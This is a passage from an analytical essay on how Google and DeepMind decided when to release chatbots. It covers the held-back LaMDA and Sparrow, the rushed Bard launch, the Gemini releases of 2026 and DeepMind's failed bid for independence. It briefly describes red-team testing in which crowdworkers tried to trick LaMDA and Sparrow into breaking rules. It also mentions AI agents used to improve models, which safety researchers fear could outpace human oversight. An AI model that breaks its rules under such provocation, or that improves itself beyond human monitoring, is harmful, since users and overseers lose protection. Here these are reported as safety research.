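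Nemade has explained the refusals twice, with a different emphasis each time. In the Journal's article, he gave the leaders' stated reason, the AI Principles. In an October 2023 interview with Kantrowitz, *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, he blamed worries about public relations and the memory of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its users, and within 24 hours they had taught it to express sympathy for Hitler.

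The first account may accurately describe what leaders told the team, and the second what Nemade thought was worrying them. He also believes that Google would have kept holding the technology back if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act. But he worked on the chatbot only until 2020, so he was not on the team for the later decisions. As a product manager, he also has an interest in saying that his product was ready and his bosses were timid.

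In April 2026, Pichai said on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, that Google had conceived of ChatGPT before OpenAI, in the form of LaMDA. But the version he saw was "a lot more toxic", he said, and the company couldn't possibly have released it. It had not been through complete reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. He said Google may also have set a higher bar for quality because of its experience with search.

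A chief executive would rather say his company held back a toxic chatbot than admit it failed to see the chatbot's value. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presented Pichai's remarks as a defence of waiting, but the transcript is less flattering to Google. Pichai said the company had been trying to work out how to release LaMDA, and that it may have missed a signal in how quickly language models were improving at writing code. These admissions make the rest of his account somewhat more believable.

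The remarks from December 2022 are better evidence, because Pichai and Dean made them to their own staff before Google had released a competing chatbot. But employees were asking why a much smaller company had overtaken Google, and it was more comfortable to say that Google had more to lose than to admit it had been slow. Still, executives who wanted only to look responsible would have talked about safety and not mentioned reputation.

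### A flawed product with a famous name

LaMDA was unreliable. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, checked its replies to 784 conversational prompts and found that known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world. They also had crowdworkers try to provoke the model into harmful or biased replies. Training made its replies much safer, but they remained far less safe than the replies crowdworkers wrote to the same kind of prompts.

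LaMDA did no better in trials that resembled real products. When it played Mount Everest for people who wanted to learn about the mountain, about 30% of its replies contained facts that the testers could not trace to a known source. As a music adviser, it failed to recommend any music in about 9% of replies and gave a broken link in about 7%. Thoppilan and colleagues called their work a recipe that Google could eventually use to make versions fit for release. Shazeer and De Freitas co-wrote the paper, though they had as much reason as anyone to say that LaMDA was ready.

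Still, ChatGPT had similar faults when OpenAI released it. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* pointed out at the time that ChatGPT often gave wildly wrong answers with complete confidence. LaMDA's faults are a good reason to keep it out of a search engine, but a weaker reason to refuse a demonstration with a warning label, and an even weaker reason to refuse the limited release that Meena's developers had proposed.

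There is solid evidence that safety and fairness mattered too, because Google did work it would not have needed to do if it had been using safety as an excuse. Its researchers collected 8,000 conversations to train LaMDA to recognise and remove its own unsafe replies, and based their definition of "unsafe" on the AI Principles. In 2022 the company brought in specialists to attack the model, and Chung reported that they found further problems, including replies that stereotyped people by gender or culture.

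Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru fits the safety explanation less well. Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models such as LaMDA. She said the company fired her in late 2020 because she would not retract it and had complained to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the paper was not rigorous enough. Whoever is right, Google rejected a warning about this technology from its own researcher while telling LaMDA's developers that their chatbot was not safe enough to release.

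Google also changed its standard for release once it had a rival. In February 2023, when it announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, Google said it wanted testers to have the chatbot even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about the technology. Similar models were still making things up, so the AI Principles either had not required a perfect chatbot or had stopped requiring one.

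Fear of damage to the brand explains more of the evidence. Dean and Pichai themselves gave it as a reason, and Nemade and the Journal's sources independently agree. It also explains why a company would turn down even a small trial, since a single screenshot of a racist reply can end up in the newspapers. Google had already had such a scandal in 2015, when its image-tagging software labelled Black people as gorillas.

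The disputes over Gebru and Lemoine explain less of Google's caution than people sometimes suggest. They could not have influenced Google's first refusal, though Tay could have, because Google declined to release Meena in January 2020, months before Gebru left and more than two years before Lemoine went public. The disputes may have prolonged the caution, as the Journal's sources believe, but Pichai was still willing to show LaMDA on stage about half a year after Gebru left.

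The most cynical explanation is that Google was protecting its search advertising. According to the Journal, executives did worry about that business, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. But they feared that a bad demonstration would damage it, so this was again a fear for the brand. The replacement effect would mean that Google held LaMDA back because people might like it and stop visiting the pages where the company sells advertisements. People at Google must have known this was possible, since Shazeer and De Freitas were telling colleagues that chatbots would transform search.

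No insider has said that executives blocked LaMDA to protect Google's advertising, and some of the company's conduct suggests otherwise. Google announced in 2021 that it wanted conversational AI in more of its products. Elizabeth Reid, its vice president of search, said that staff had been demonstrating search tools with AI-written answers internally since early 2022. Google had also put technology from LaMDA's development into its search engine, to recognise when a person might need help and direct them to an organisation that offers it. There the model ran in the background, without writing answers for users. A company might use a language model this way to protect its advertising, or because it was afraid of what the model would write.

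Poor quality and fear for the brand are best treated as one explanation, because LaMDA made things up and sometimes offended people, and such faults would have hurt Google more than they hurt OpenAI. This is a case of a corporate parent's reputation restraining its lab. But the restraint was fragile because it depended on a release looking riskier than waiting, and ChatGPT made waiting riskier almost overnight.

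### DeepMind's Sparrow

If the caution had been limited to Google's executives, its sister company DeepMind might have behaved differently. DeepMind announced its own chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow. The researchers wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Paid participants picked the best of several replies, and in separate conversations tried to trick the model into breaking a particular rule. The researchers used both kinds of judgment to train Sparrow by reinforcement learning, the step Pichai says LaMDA lacked. Participants still got Sparrow to break a rule in 8% of attempts. An earlier version without this training broke the rules about three times as often, according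 to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). When Sparrow cited evidence for a factual answer, the answer was plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

These figures look a little better than LaMDA's, although the two teams used different tests. DeepMind still did not release Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules needed much more work before real-world use, and that their training could make some kinds of bias worse. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who led the work, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types".

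There is no report that Google ordered DeepMind to hold Sparrow back, and Irving's reasons sound like a researcher's, with no mention of brands or search. So the lab itself seems to have chosen to be cautious. But it gave up little by waiting, because it had no consumer app that needed a chatbot and had only just finished the paper. It is normal for a research lab not to turn a new prototype into a product within ten weeks, whoever owns it.

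DeepMind's plans changed after ChatGPT, as Google's did. In January 2023 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Time that the company was considering a private trial of Sparrow that year, and that it was taking its time to work on features such as citing sources. He also urged competitors to be more careful with powerful AI. A few weeks later, in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis* (Fulterer, 2023), he said that invented answers did not matter much in a chatbot meant for entertainment but would in one that gave medical advice, and that DeepMind was deciding what its product had to do before its public release. In March DeepMind still planned a wider release, according to Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). Sparrow never became a public product, but its developers' caution did not stop DeepMind from planning one.

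### What the delay achieved

By holding LaMDA back, Google kept a flawed chatbot away from a great many people. If Google had put LaMDA into Assistant, and one in ten of Assistant's 500 million monthly users had asked it one factual question a month, it would have given 50 million answers a month. At the rate Thoppilan and colleagues measured, about 13 million of those answers would have contained claims that known sources did not support. Not all of those claims would have been false, and most of the false ones would have been harmless. But some would have been about medicines or money, and people would have heard them from a product they already trusted.

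The refusals may also have spared some users the less obvious harm of becoming too attached to LaMDA. Thoppilan and colleagues warned that people treat humanlike machines as human even when they know better, and that their safety tests could not detect slow effects such as emotional dependence. Lemoine, an engineer who knew what LaMDA was, still came to believe that it had feelings, so Google had good reason to expect that some members of the public would too.

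But the public waited less than three years after Meena before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI built ChatGPT on the Transformer, whose design Google had published in 2017, so Google's decision to withhold its own chatbot mainly affected which company released one first.

LaMDA's developers worried about insults, stereotypes, falsehoods and bad advice. None of these harms was a catastrophe, and nobody involved suggested that the model could help someone build a weapon. So we can't tell from this episode whether Google would hold back a model that was dangerous but unlikely to embarrass it.

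Refusing small trials probably hurt safety as well. Thoppilan and colleagues reported that LaMDA's testers were good at finding common faults but bad at finding rare ones, and they wanted larger and more varied groups of testers. By October 2022, Google itself was calling outside feedback the most helpful next step for LaMDA, more than two years after Meena's developers had asked for a limited release. If Google had agreed to that request, outside researchers could have started looking for rare faults while very few people were exposed to them. A staged release is the cautious way to limit harm to users, though it can look reckless to a company worried about bad press.

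The refusals also led Shazeer and De Freitas, the two people at Google who most wanted to release a chatbot, to leave. Shazeer later said they decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup", and their startup, Character.AI, was open to the public by the end of 2022. Long conversations with its characters, like those in the Garcia case, were more likely to make users dependent than an app about dogs was. Because Shazeer and De Freitas ran Character.AI, they no longer needed approval from executives worried about Google's reputation, and the new company had no established reputation to protect.

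## Why did Google speed up after ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than four months later, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public, although members of its review team had judged Bard unready. Sundar Pichai, who had refused to promise a release of LaMDA, ran the company throughout, so a change of leadership can't explain the change of policy. Internal documents and employees' accounts show fairly precisely which standards Google lowered.

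### The code red

Grant and Metz reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Pichai took part in meetings on AI strategy and upended the plans of many groups. One executive described the effort as make or break for Google's future. Managers reassigned staff from several departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May. Some came from Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse and harmful content.

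A specialist in harmful content can often do more to make a chatbot safe while engineers are still building it than in a review at the end. But the safety staff Google moved onto product teams now had to get products out by a deadline, which made it harder for them to advise against a release.

In January 2023, the New York Times reported more details from a slide presentation, in an article the Deccan Herald also published. Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that included Jeff Dean and the chief legal officer, Kent Walker, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch to discuss the company's AI plans. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features.

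Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had left their daily roles in 2019 but returned for several meetings at Pichai's invitation. They approved plans and suggested more ways to put chatbots into search. Together they control most of Alphabet's votes, so the people with the most power over the parent company supported moving faster.

Google also changed how it reviewed products. According to the Times, it set up a "Green Lane" fast track that pushed the employees who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve new technology more quickly. Teams developing AI would be able to do some of their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor, remarked on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and he was right. He also promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

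Google set two standards in the slides. For the search demonstration, it prioritized factual accuracy, safety and removing misinformation. For other products the standard was lower, and Google would try to limit hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it, for example by blocking certain words. Google thus kept its strictest standard for the product closest to its most valuable brand, as a company worried about reputation spillover would. The main risks listed in the slides were copyright, privacy and antitrust, all of which can lead to lawsuits.

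### Bard's approval

*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that also ran in Insurance Journal, is the fullest account of Bard's release. It is based on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. At the time, Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles and suggested that faster releases might require some compromises.

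Engineers would still have to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety. But Gennai said that for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough, rather than 99%. These percentages measured a product's readiness, not the share of a chatbot's answers that were unbiased. Gennai was speaking about launches in general, three months before Bard's, and nobody has published Bard's score. Still, the person in charge of applying the principles was prepared to lower a standard so that products could come out sooner.

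Google asked employees to test Bard shortly before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another asked how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would end in a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death. In February an employee had already asked the company not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless", in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

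In March, members of Gennai's team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards and called it an "experiment".

Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She did not dispute that the reviewers thought Bard unready. If her account is right, senior executives knew about the warnings when they launched Bard. In both accounts, people with a commercial reason to launch overruled the safety reviewers.

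According to the employees, Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. The label also gave users fair warning, and Google may have meant it to. But it protected Google more than users, because the company could say it had never promised reliable answers, while a diver who followed the chatbot's bad advice would be in the same danger with or without the label. The new name also put a little distance between Bard's mistakes and Google Search.

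Eighteen people are a tiny part of Google's workforce, and other employees believed that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. They may have been right, as no published test from the time settles the question. But executives had judged LaMDA by a different standard, when there was no famous rival to compare it with. Developers later wrote this kind of comparison with rivals into their safety frameworks as competitor clauses.

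Google's review process was weak before the company hurried it. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, the cloud division's deals and products, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Staff responsible for safety and ethics said they had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Layoffs in January 2023 removed at least three members of the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programs. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams.

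Some of the changes that sped Google up did not reduce safety. Before the code red, engineers found it so hard to get access to Google's most advanced models that they often tried ideas on other companies' models first. Gaurav Nemade, Meena's former product manager, told Bloomberg that he saw positive changes coming from the pressure. Giving employees access to a model is very different from releasing it to the public, and it probably helped Google find faults.

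### Why a search business can delay a chatbot or hurry it

Chatbots threatened Google's advertising as well as its reputation. Ads brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the year before ChatGPT. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a start-up building similar technology, told Grant and Metz that Google had a "business model issue", because people who get a perfect answer don't click on ads.

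The economist Kenneth Arrow explained the replacement effect in 1962. A newcomer gains all the profit from a new product, but an established monopolist gains only the difference between the new profits and the old ones they replace.

Suppose search earns a company 100. Releasing a chatbot would take 15 from search, earn 10, and carry an expected reputational loss of 8. Releasing it yields 100 − 15 + 10 − 8 = 87 and waiting yields 100, so the company waits. Even if the chatbot were flawless and carried no reputational loss, releasing it would yield only 95, so the company would still wait. Such a company can sincerely call itself cautious, but nobody can tell how cautious it is until its commercial interests change.

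Now suppose that the company's chatbot is as unreliable as before, but a rival has one that would take 30 from search if the company waits. Waiting then yields 70, while releasing still yields 87 if the company's chatbot keeps all the users who would otherwise have left. The company should now release. Waiting would be better only if the expected reputational loss exceeded 25.

It is optimistic to assume the company would keep all those users. If the rival took another 10 from search after the release, the company would earn 77, and a reputational loss above 15 would make waiting the better choice. Releasing would remain better as long as the rival took less than 17.

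The size of the existing business matters a lot. The figures below assume that the company's own chatbot takes 15% of that business, that a rival's chatbot takes 30% if the company waits, and that the company's chatbot earns 10 in every case.

| Earnings of the existing business | Largest reputational loss the company would risk with no rival | Largest reputational loss it would risk once a rival has launched |
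|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 100 | Would not release at all | 25 |

A large existing business makes a company more reluctant to release a product when it has no competitor, and more willing to take the risk once a competitor appears. This can explain both Google's refusal to release LaMDA and its rush to release Bard. A bigger company usually has a more valuable name, so its expected reputational loss would also be higher, but in the example that loss would have to rise from 8 to more than 25 to hold back the company with the largest business.

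After ChatGPT, releasing an unreliable chatbot probably posed less risk to Google's reputation. Millions of people had learned that chatbots make things up, so another unreliable one was less of a scandal, and the "experiment" label lowered expectations further. Meanwhile, losing search traffic became easier to imagine. Executives could not know in December 2022 how many users would leave, and they acted out of fear of losing them. By April 2023, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's technology, as the search engine on its devices.

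Economists usually trace the argument for moving first to a 1982 paper by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. They showed that a monopolist may pay more for a new technology than a newcomer would, because it has more to lose. If the newcomer gets the technology, the two companies compete and together earn less than the monopolist did alone. The monopolist can prevent this by acquiring the technology first, sometimes without using it.

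Gilbert and Newbery argue that a dominant firm has an incentive to innovate early to keep rivals out of its market. Google did not do that with chatbots. It had the technology first but held it back, then launched Bard as a defence against OpenAI, which was already in the market. The argument fits the next stage better, when Google was trying to put generative AI into millions of phones and homes before OpenAI and Microsoft could.

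These calculations count harm to the public only when it leads to lost customers or lawsuits for the company. They also can't show that Google released Bard only for money. Pichai has said that LaMDA was too toxic to release, and Google may have improved the technology by March 2023. But a better chatbot would not have required Google to accept lower fairness scores, so improvement alone doesn't convincingly explain the release.

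### The founders' push

In early 2024 Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and Pichai sent employees a stern memo. Brin said in March that the error was clearly bad, but that any company's text model would say some "pretty weird things" if people tested it deeply (Fortune (2024)). Google carried on after the scandal, although in 2020 its executives' fear of one like it had been enough to stop a limited trial of Meena.

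In February 2025 Brin sent a memo to employees working on Gemini, by then the name of both Google's main models and its chatbot. He recommended working 60 hours a week because "the final race to AGI is afoot" (Ma, 2025, *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as capable as people. Brin also complained that Google's AI was "overrun with filters and punts", where a punt is a refusal to answer, and wanted employees to trust users more and stop building "nanny products" (PYMNTS, *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks*).

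Refusing harmless questions annoys users without making a chatbot safer, and a company can remove many of these refusals while still blocking instructions for making weapons. Brin could make his point without distinguishing between these two kinds of filtering, and an employee reading the memo could reasonably conclude that filters had become a career risk. The memo is good evidence of pressure from one of the parent's two most powerful shareholders, but weaker evidence of what the staff did, since Google still uses safety filters.

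Google co-founder Sergey Brin later came to see the company's caution with LaMDA, which stemmed from concern for its reputation, as a mistake. In December 2025, in remarks reproduced in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, he said Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things. He also thought the company had invested too little in AI and praised OpenAI for pursuing the idea.

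Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, had urged AI companies to be more careful in January 2023. In February 2026 he spoke of taking "calculated risks" and recovering the "shipping culture" that Google had 10 to 15 years earlier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). He still wanted the company to be rigorous about releases, but he also made almost exactly the argument for pre-emption, saying, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will."

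Google did well after speeding up. Alphabet's shares rose by about 65% in 2025, which Lichtenberg connects with the Gemini 3 model and a popular image generator. Gemini 3 did so well against its rivals that OpenAI declared a code red of its own in late 2025. OpenAI had no parent to push it, but by then it had a large business in ChatGPT, and a better chatbot could take users from ChatGPT just as ChatGPT could take them from Google Search.

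### The delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro

At Google's annual conference in May 2026, Pichai said its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google had missed three deadlines by early August. In September, Google's website still listed the model as "coming soon".

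Nearly every reported cause of the delay was about performance or organisation, though someone who remembered LaMDA might have taken it for caution. Google updated the model's training data in late June to make it better at writing code, but the results were disappointing, according to Dunya News' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The Wall Street Journal found that Google had discarded candidate models because they did not improve enough on its smaller Flash models, according to Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

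Bloomberg's sources also blamed the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro on layers of stakeholders and overlapping coding projects in DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer product teams (Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*). A corporate parent can slow its lab down in this way without making anyone safer. A start-up with one main product has fewer departments to satisfy.

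Current and former employees cited in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) also pointed to burnout and anger over a military contract. Google denied that morale was causing its models' shortcomings, but a spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays happened because Google had not made coding a priority. One of them said that Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding agents. An employee who had worked on training the models told Axios much the same. If they are right, Google's concern for its search business, which hurried it into chatbots in 2023, later held it back in coding agents. A parent with a business to defend has a reason to rush out the products that protect it, but those may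 not be the products that matter most two years later.

The only sign of a safety-related cause for Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay is that Google was talking to the US government about the model's abilities and the safety standards the industry should follow, according to 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's article. A government request had already delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer. There is no report that one delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Google would have had good reason to mention it, since a security review would reflect better on the company than a model that was poor at coding.

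Investors did not reward Google for waiting, and Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 3% after Bloomberg's report. On the July earnings call, Pichai defended the company against claims that it was losing ground (Sophia and Cai, *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*). In principle, Google could have ignored the pressure. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without it because it also had chips, a cloud business and popular products. A wealthy parent can therefore give a lab time to be careful, but Google used its time in 2026 to catch up.

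Google also kept releasing smaller models, launching four versions of Flash between May and early September. It said it had refined the last of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, partly through AI agents that repeatedly evaluated and improved the model. Brin had told employees in the spring that better coding was a step towards AI that could improve itself, and this kind of development was now part of Google's plan for catching up with competitors. Many safety researchers fear such development because people may not be able to keep up with it.

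In August, Pichai moved Hassabis out of the chief executive's job and put Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Pichai, in charge of DeepMind's daily operations. Releases then came much faster. Gemini 4 Neon, launched on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Risk has increased less than the number of launches. Neon scored only one point more than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, and several small improvements may be easier to monitor than a large one. But each new model can have faults that the last one lacked, and a company that launches one every two weeks has little time to look for them.

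### Which checks survived

On paper, Google had far more safety checks in 2026 than when it launched Bard. Google's February *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and separate expert reviews for products built on the models. In 2023, employees had described most product reviews as voluntary. Google also says it rolls out models and products around the world in phases and applies stricter protections to users under 18, so it still treats children differently, as Gennai insisted in 2022.

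Testing has grown too. In 2025, one Google team completed more than 350 exercises in which specialists tried to make Google's AI misbehave. Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments of the model from outside companies, including Apollo Research. It also tested the model against the capability thresholds in its safety framework, which by then included one for manipulating people on a large scale.

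Higher up, an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members gives the parent company a formal role in considering the most serious dangers. The council makes recommendations but does not approve launches.

Google wrote this description itself, and the number of exercises doesn't show how many of them delayed a product. Bard also went through a review procedure, and executives received the reviewers' objections but launched it anyway. The test of the new forum is whether it can block a model that Pichai and Brin want to release. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not establish that anyone at Google DeepMind had that power.

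The release of Gemini 4 Carbon is better evidence, because Google gave up some immediate sales. On 28 October 2026 it announced the model, which was unusually good at finding and fixing security flaws, but gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Google wanted to collect feedback and improve the guardrails before a wider release. Google restricted access even though Carbon had just taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index and the company badly needed a success.

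This was a staged release of the kind that Meena's developers had asked for, and it addressed a more serious danger than an offensive reply. Concern for the brand does not obviously explain caution about cyberattacks. Google was less strict about the faults that had worried it in LaMDA. Carbon made up more answers than the previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, on a test of factual knowledge, and Google did not treat that as a reason to withhold it from the public.

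The government may deserve part of the credit. In June, a US export control order had led Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for everyone until it added safeguards. Google could expect similar trouble if it released a powerful hacking tool to everyone without warning. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) notes that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary testing of models before release.

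The restriction lasted 13 days. On 10 November, Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Two weeks is enough to find some ways around a model's guardrails, but organisations often take longer to fix a security flaw they know about. Google released Neon to the public eight days after Carbon's wider release, without restricting access first. It could probably reuse many of Carbon's guardrails, which people outside the company had been testing for three weeks.

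## Could DeepMind keep control of safety decisions after Google bought it?

When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in January 2014, for about $650 million, they negotiated promises about who would control its most dangerous technology and what Google could use it for. They then spent years trying to give those promises a stronger legal basis, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Five years later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use DeepMind's models for any lawful purpose.

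### The terms of the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), an investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that the company had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. Hassabis wanted Google's money and computing power but meant to keep control, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms.

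One condition was Google's promise that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military purposes, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a safety researcher who resigned over the Pentagon agreement. When an interviewer later reminded Hassabis of a contract saying this, he defended Google's change of policy and did not dispute that the contract had existed.

The other main condition was the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that senior London barristers drew up before the sale. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it. Hodson learned of the agreement from an anonymous source, who said it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A second source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it.

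If this account is right, the founders could have refused to hand an AGI over to Google, but the agreement gave them no similar right over anything less capable, such as a chatbot or a program for cooling data centres. There is also no agreed test for AGI, so if the founders had wanted to withhold a system that Google wanted, the two sides would first have had to argue about whether the agreement covered it. Google probably found it much easier to concede control over something that did not exist than over its next product.

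Google had also promised a board to oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. A safety board with outside members met only once, in August 2015, so it provided no continuing oversight. It is not publicly known whether this was the Ethics Board named in the contract. In late 2015 Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit. Some people who left DeepMind thought a nonprofit was a safer place to develop AI than a company owned by Alphabet.

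### Four designs for independence

Google reorganised itself in 2015 under a new holding company, Alphabet, which could own other businesses alongside Google. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of those businesses, as Google's self-driving car project soon did. Sebastian Mallaby describes the negotiations in his biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, which Colossus excerpted in March 2026.

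In one design, DeepMind would have had a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. With all nine voting, a majority needed five, so DeepMind could have refused an order from Alphabet if it persuaded two independents that the order was dangerous. Alphabet could also have overruled the founders with the support of two independents. The board would have had much broader power than the 2014 agreement gave, because it could have considered any decision without waiting for AGI.

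Pichai objected that AI was central to Google's products. This was reasonable from his position, because Google's search, advertising and much else would have depended on technology from a company in which Alphabet had only a third of the board's votes. People familiar with the talks have said that Ruth Porat, Alphabet's finance chief, and other executives also opposed a separation. The executives pointed out that DeepMind, unlike the car project, had only one customer, Google.

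The founders also planned to leave Google with money from outside investors, and at a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff that they intended to break away. An independent DeepMind could have refused anything Google asked for. But Google was DeepMind's sole shareholder, so it could refuse to sell. Without Google's agreement, the founders could have resigned and hoped their researchers would follow, but they would have had to start again without DeepMind. New investors would also have expected a return, so leaving might have replaced pressure from Google with similar pressure from them.

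Still, Hassabis had bargaining power because employees might leave. Hodson found that many were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, which would rather have them work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. By 2019 the founders and early employees were also nearing the date when they could leave with their full payout from the sale, though a source told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed the founders' date back by two years.

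In 2018 Google and DeepMind agreed on a term sheet that included $15 billion of funding. A term sheet outlines a deal but usually doesn't oblige anyone to complete it. Control of the budget matters as much as board votes, because a parent company that loses a vote can still cut off funding. With a guaranteed budget, DeepMind could have turned down commercial work or held back a model without worrying about how to pay its researchers.

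The $15 billion would have covered almost 23 years of losses at DeepMind's 2019 level of £477 million, or about $660 million. But the cost of competing in AI then rose so fast that by 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing alone. A separate DeepMind that wanted to keep up would have needed more money well before then. It might have had to ask Google, which could then have set new conditions.

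The founders also suggested giving DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The directors could then have withheld a profitable system without having to justify the decision to shareholders. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had invested in DeepMind, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), which summarises Parmy Olson's Wall Street Journal article.

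DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy". But Google's Advanced Technology Review Council would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's future work. DeepMind had asked for a board that could resist Google's commercial interests, but most of the council's members were senior Google executives responsible for those interests. The council later discussed Google's response to ChatGPT.

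Google had already shown how quickly it could take over part of the lab. In 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, which developed an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. He promised that patients' data would never be linked with Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018, the year of the term sheet, Google absorbed the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that Google could not use the data in other products.

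DeepMind Health also had a panel of outside reviewers, and one of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought it was more for show than for oversight. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a company director. DeepMind said it did not recall this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended the panel by saying that its members could speak publicly about what they found. If Bracken's account is accurate, at least one founder was more interested in having outsiders restrain Google than DeepMind itself.

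Hassabis concluded from the talks that he had been asking for the wrong thing. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he told Mallaby, in a passage Turner quotes. He thought a board would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis, and that rules written years in advance would set the wrong limits. He thought it was better to earn the trust of Google's leaders and be present when a safety question came up.

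The 2015 board met only once, which supports Hassabis's low opinion of boards. But Turner points out that an executive who is present when decisions are made faces the same crisis as a board would, with worse incentives, because he owns shares in the company and has friends there. An executive's objections can also stay private, so employees may never learn whether he raised any. Hassabis adopted his view after Google had refused him the alternative, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of it.

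### Research without sales

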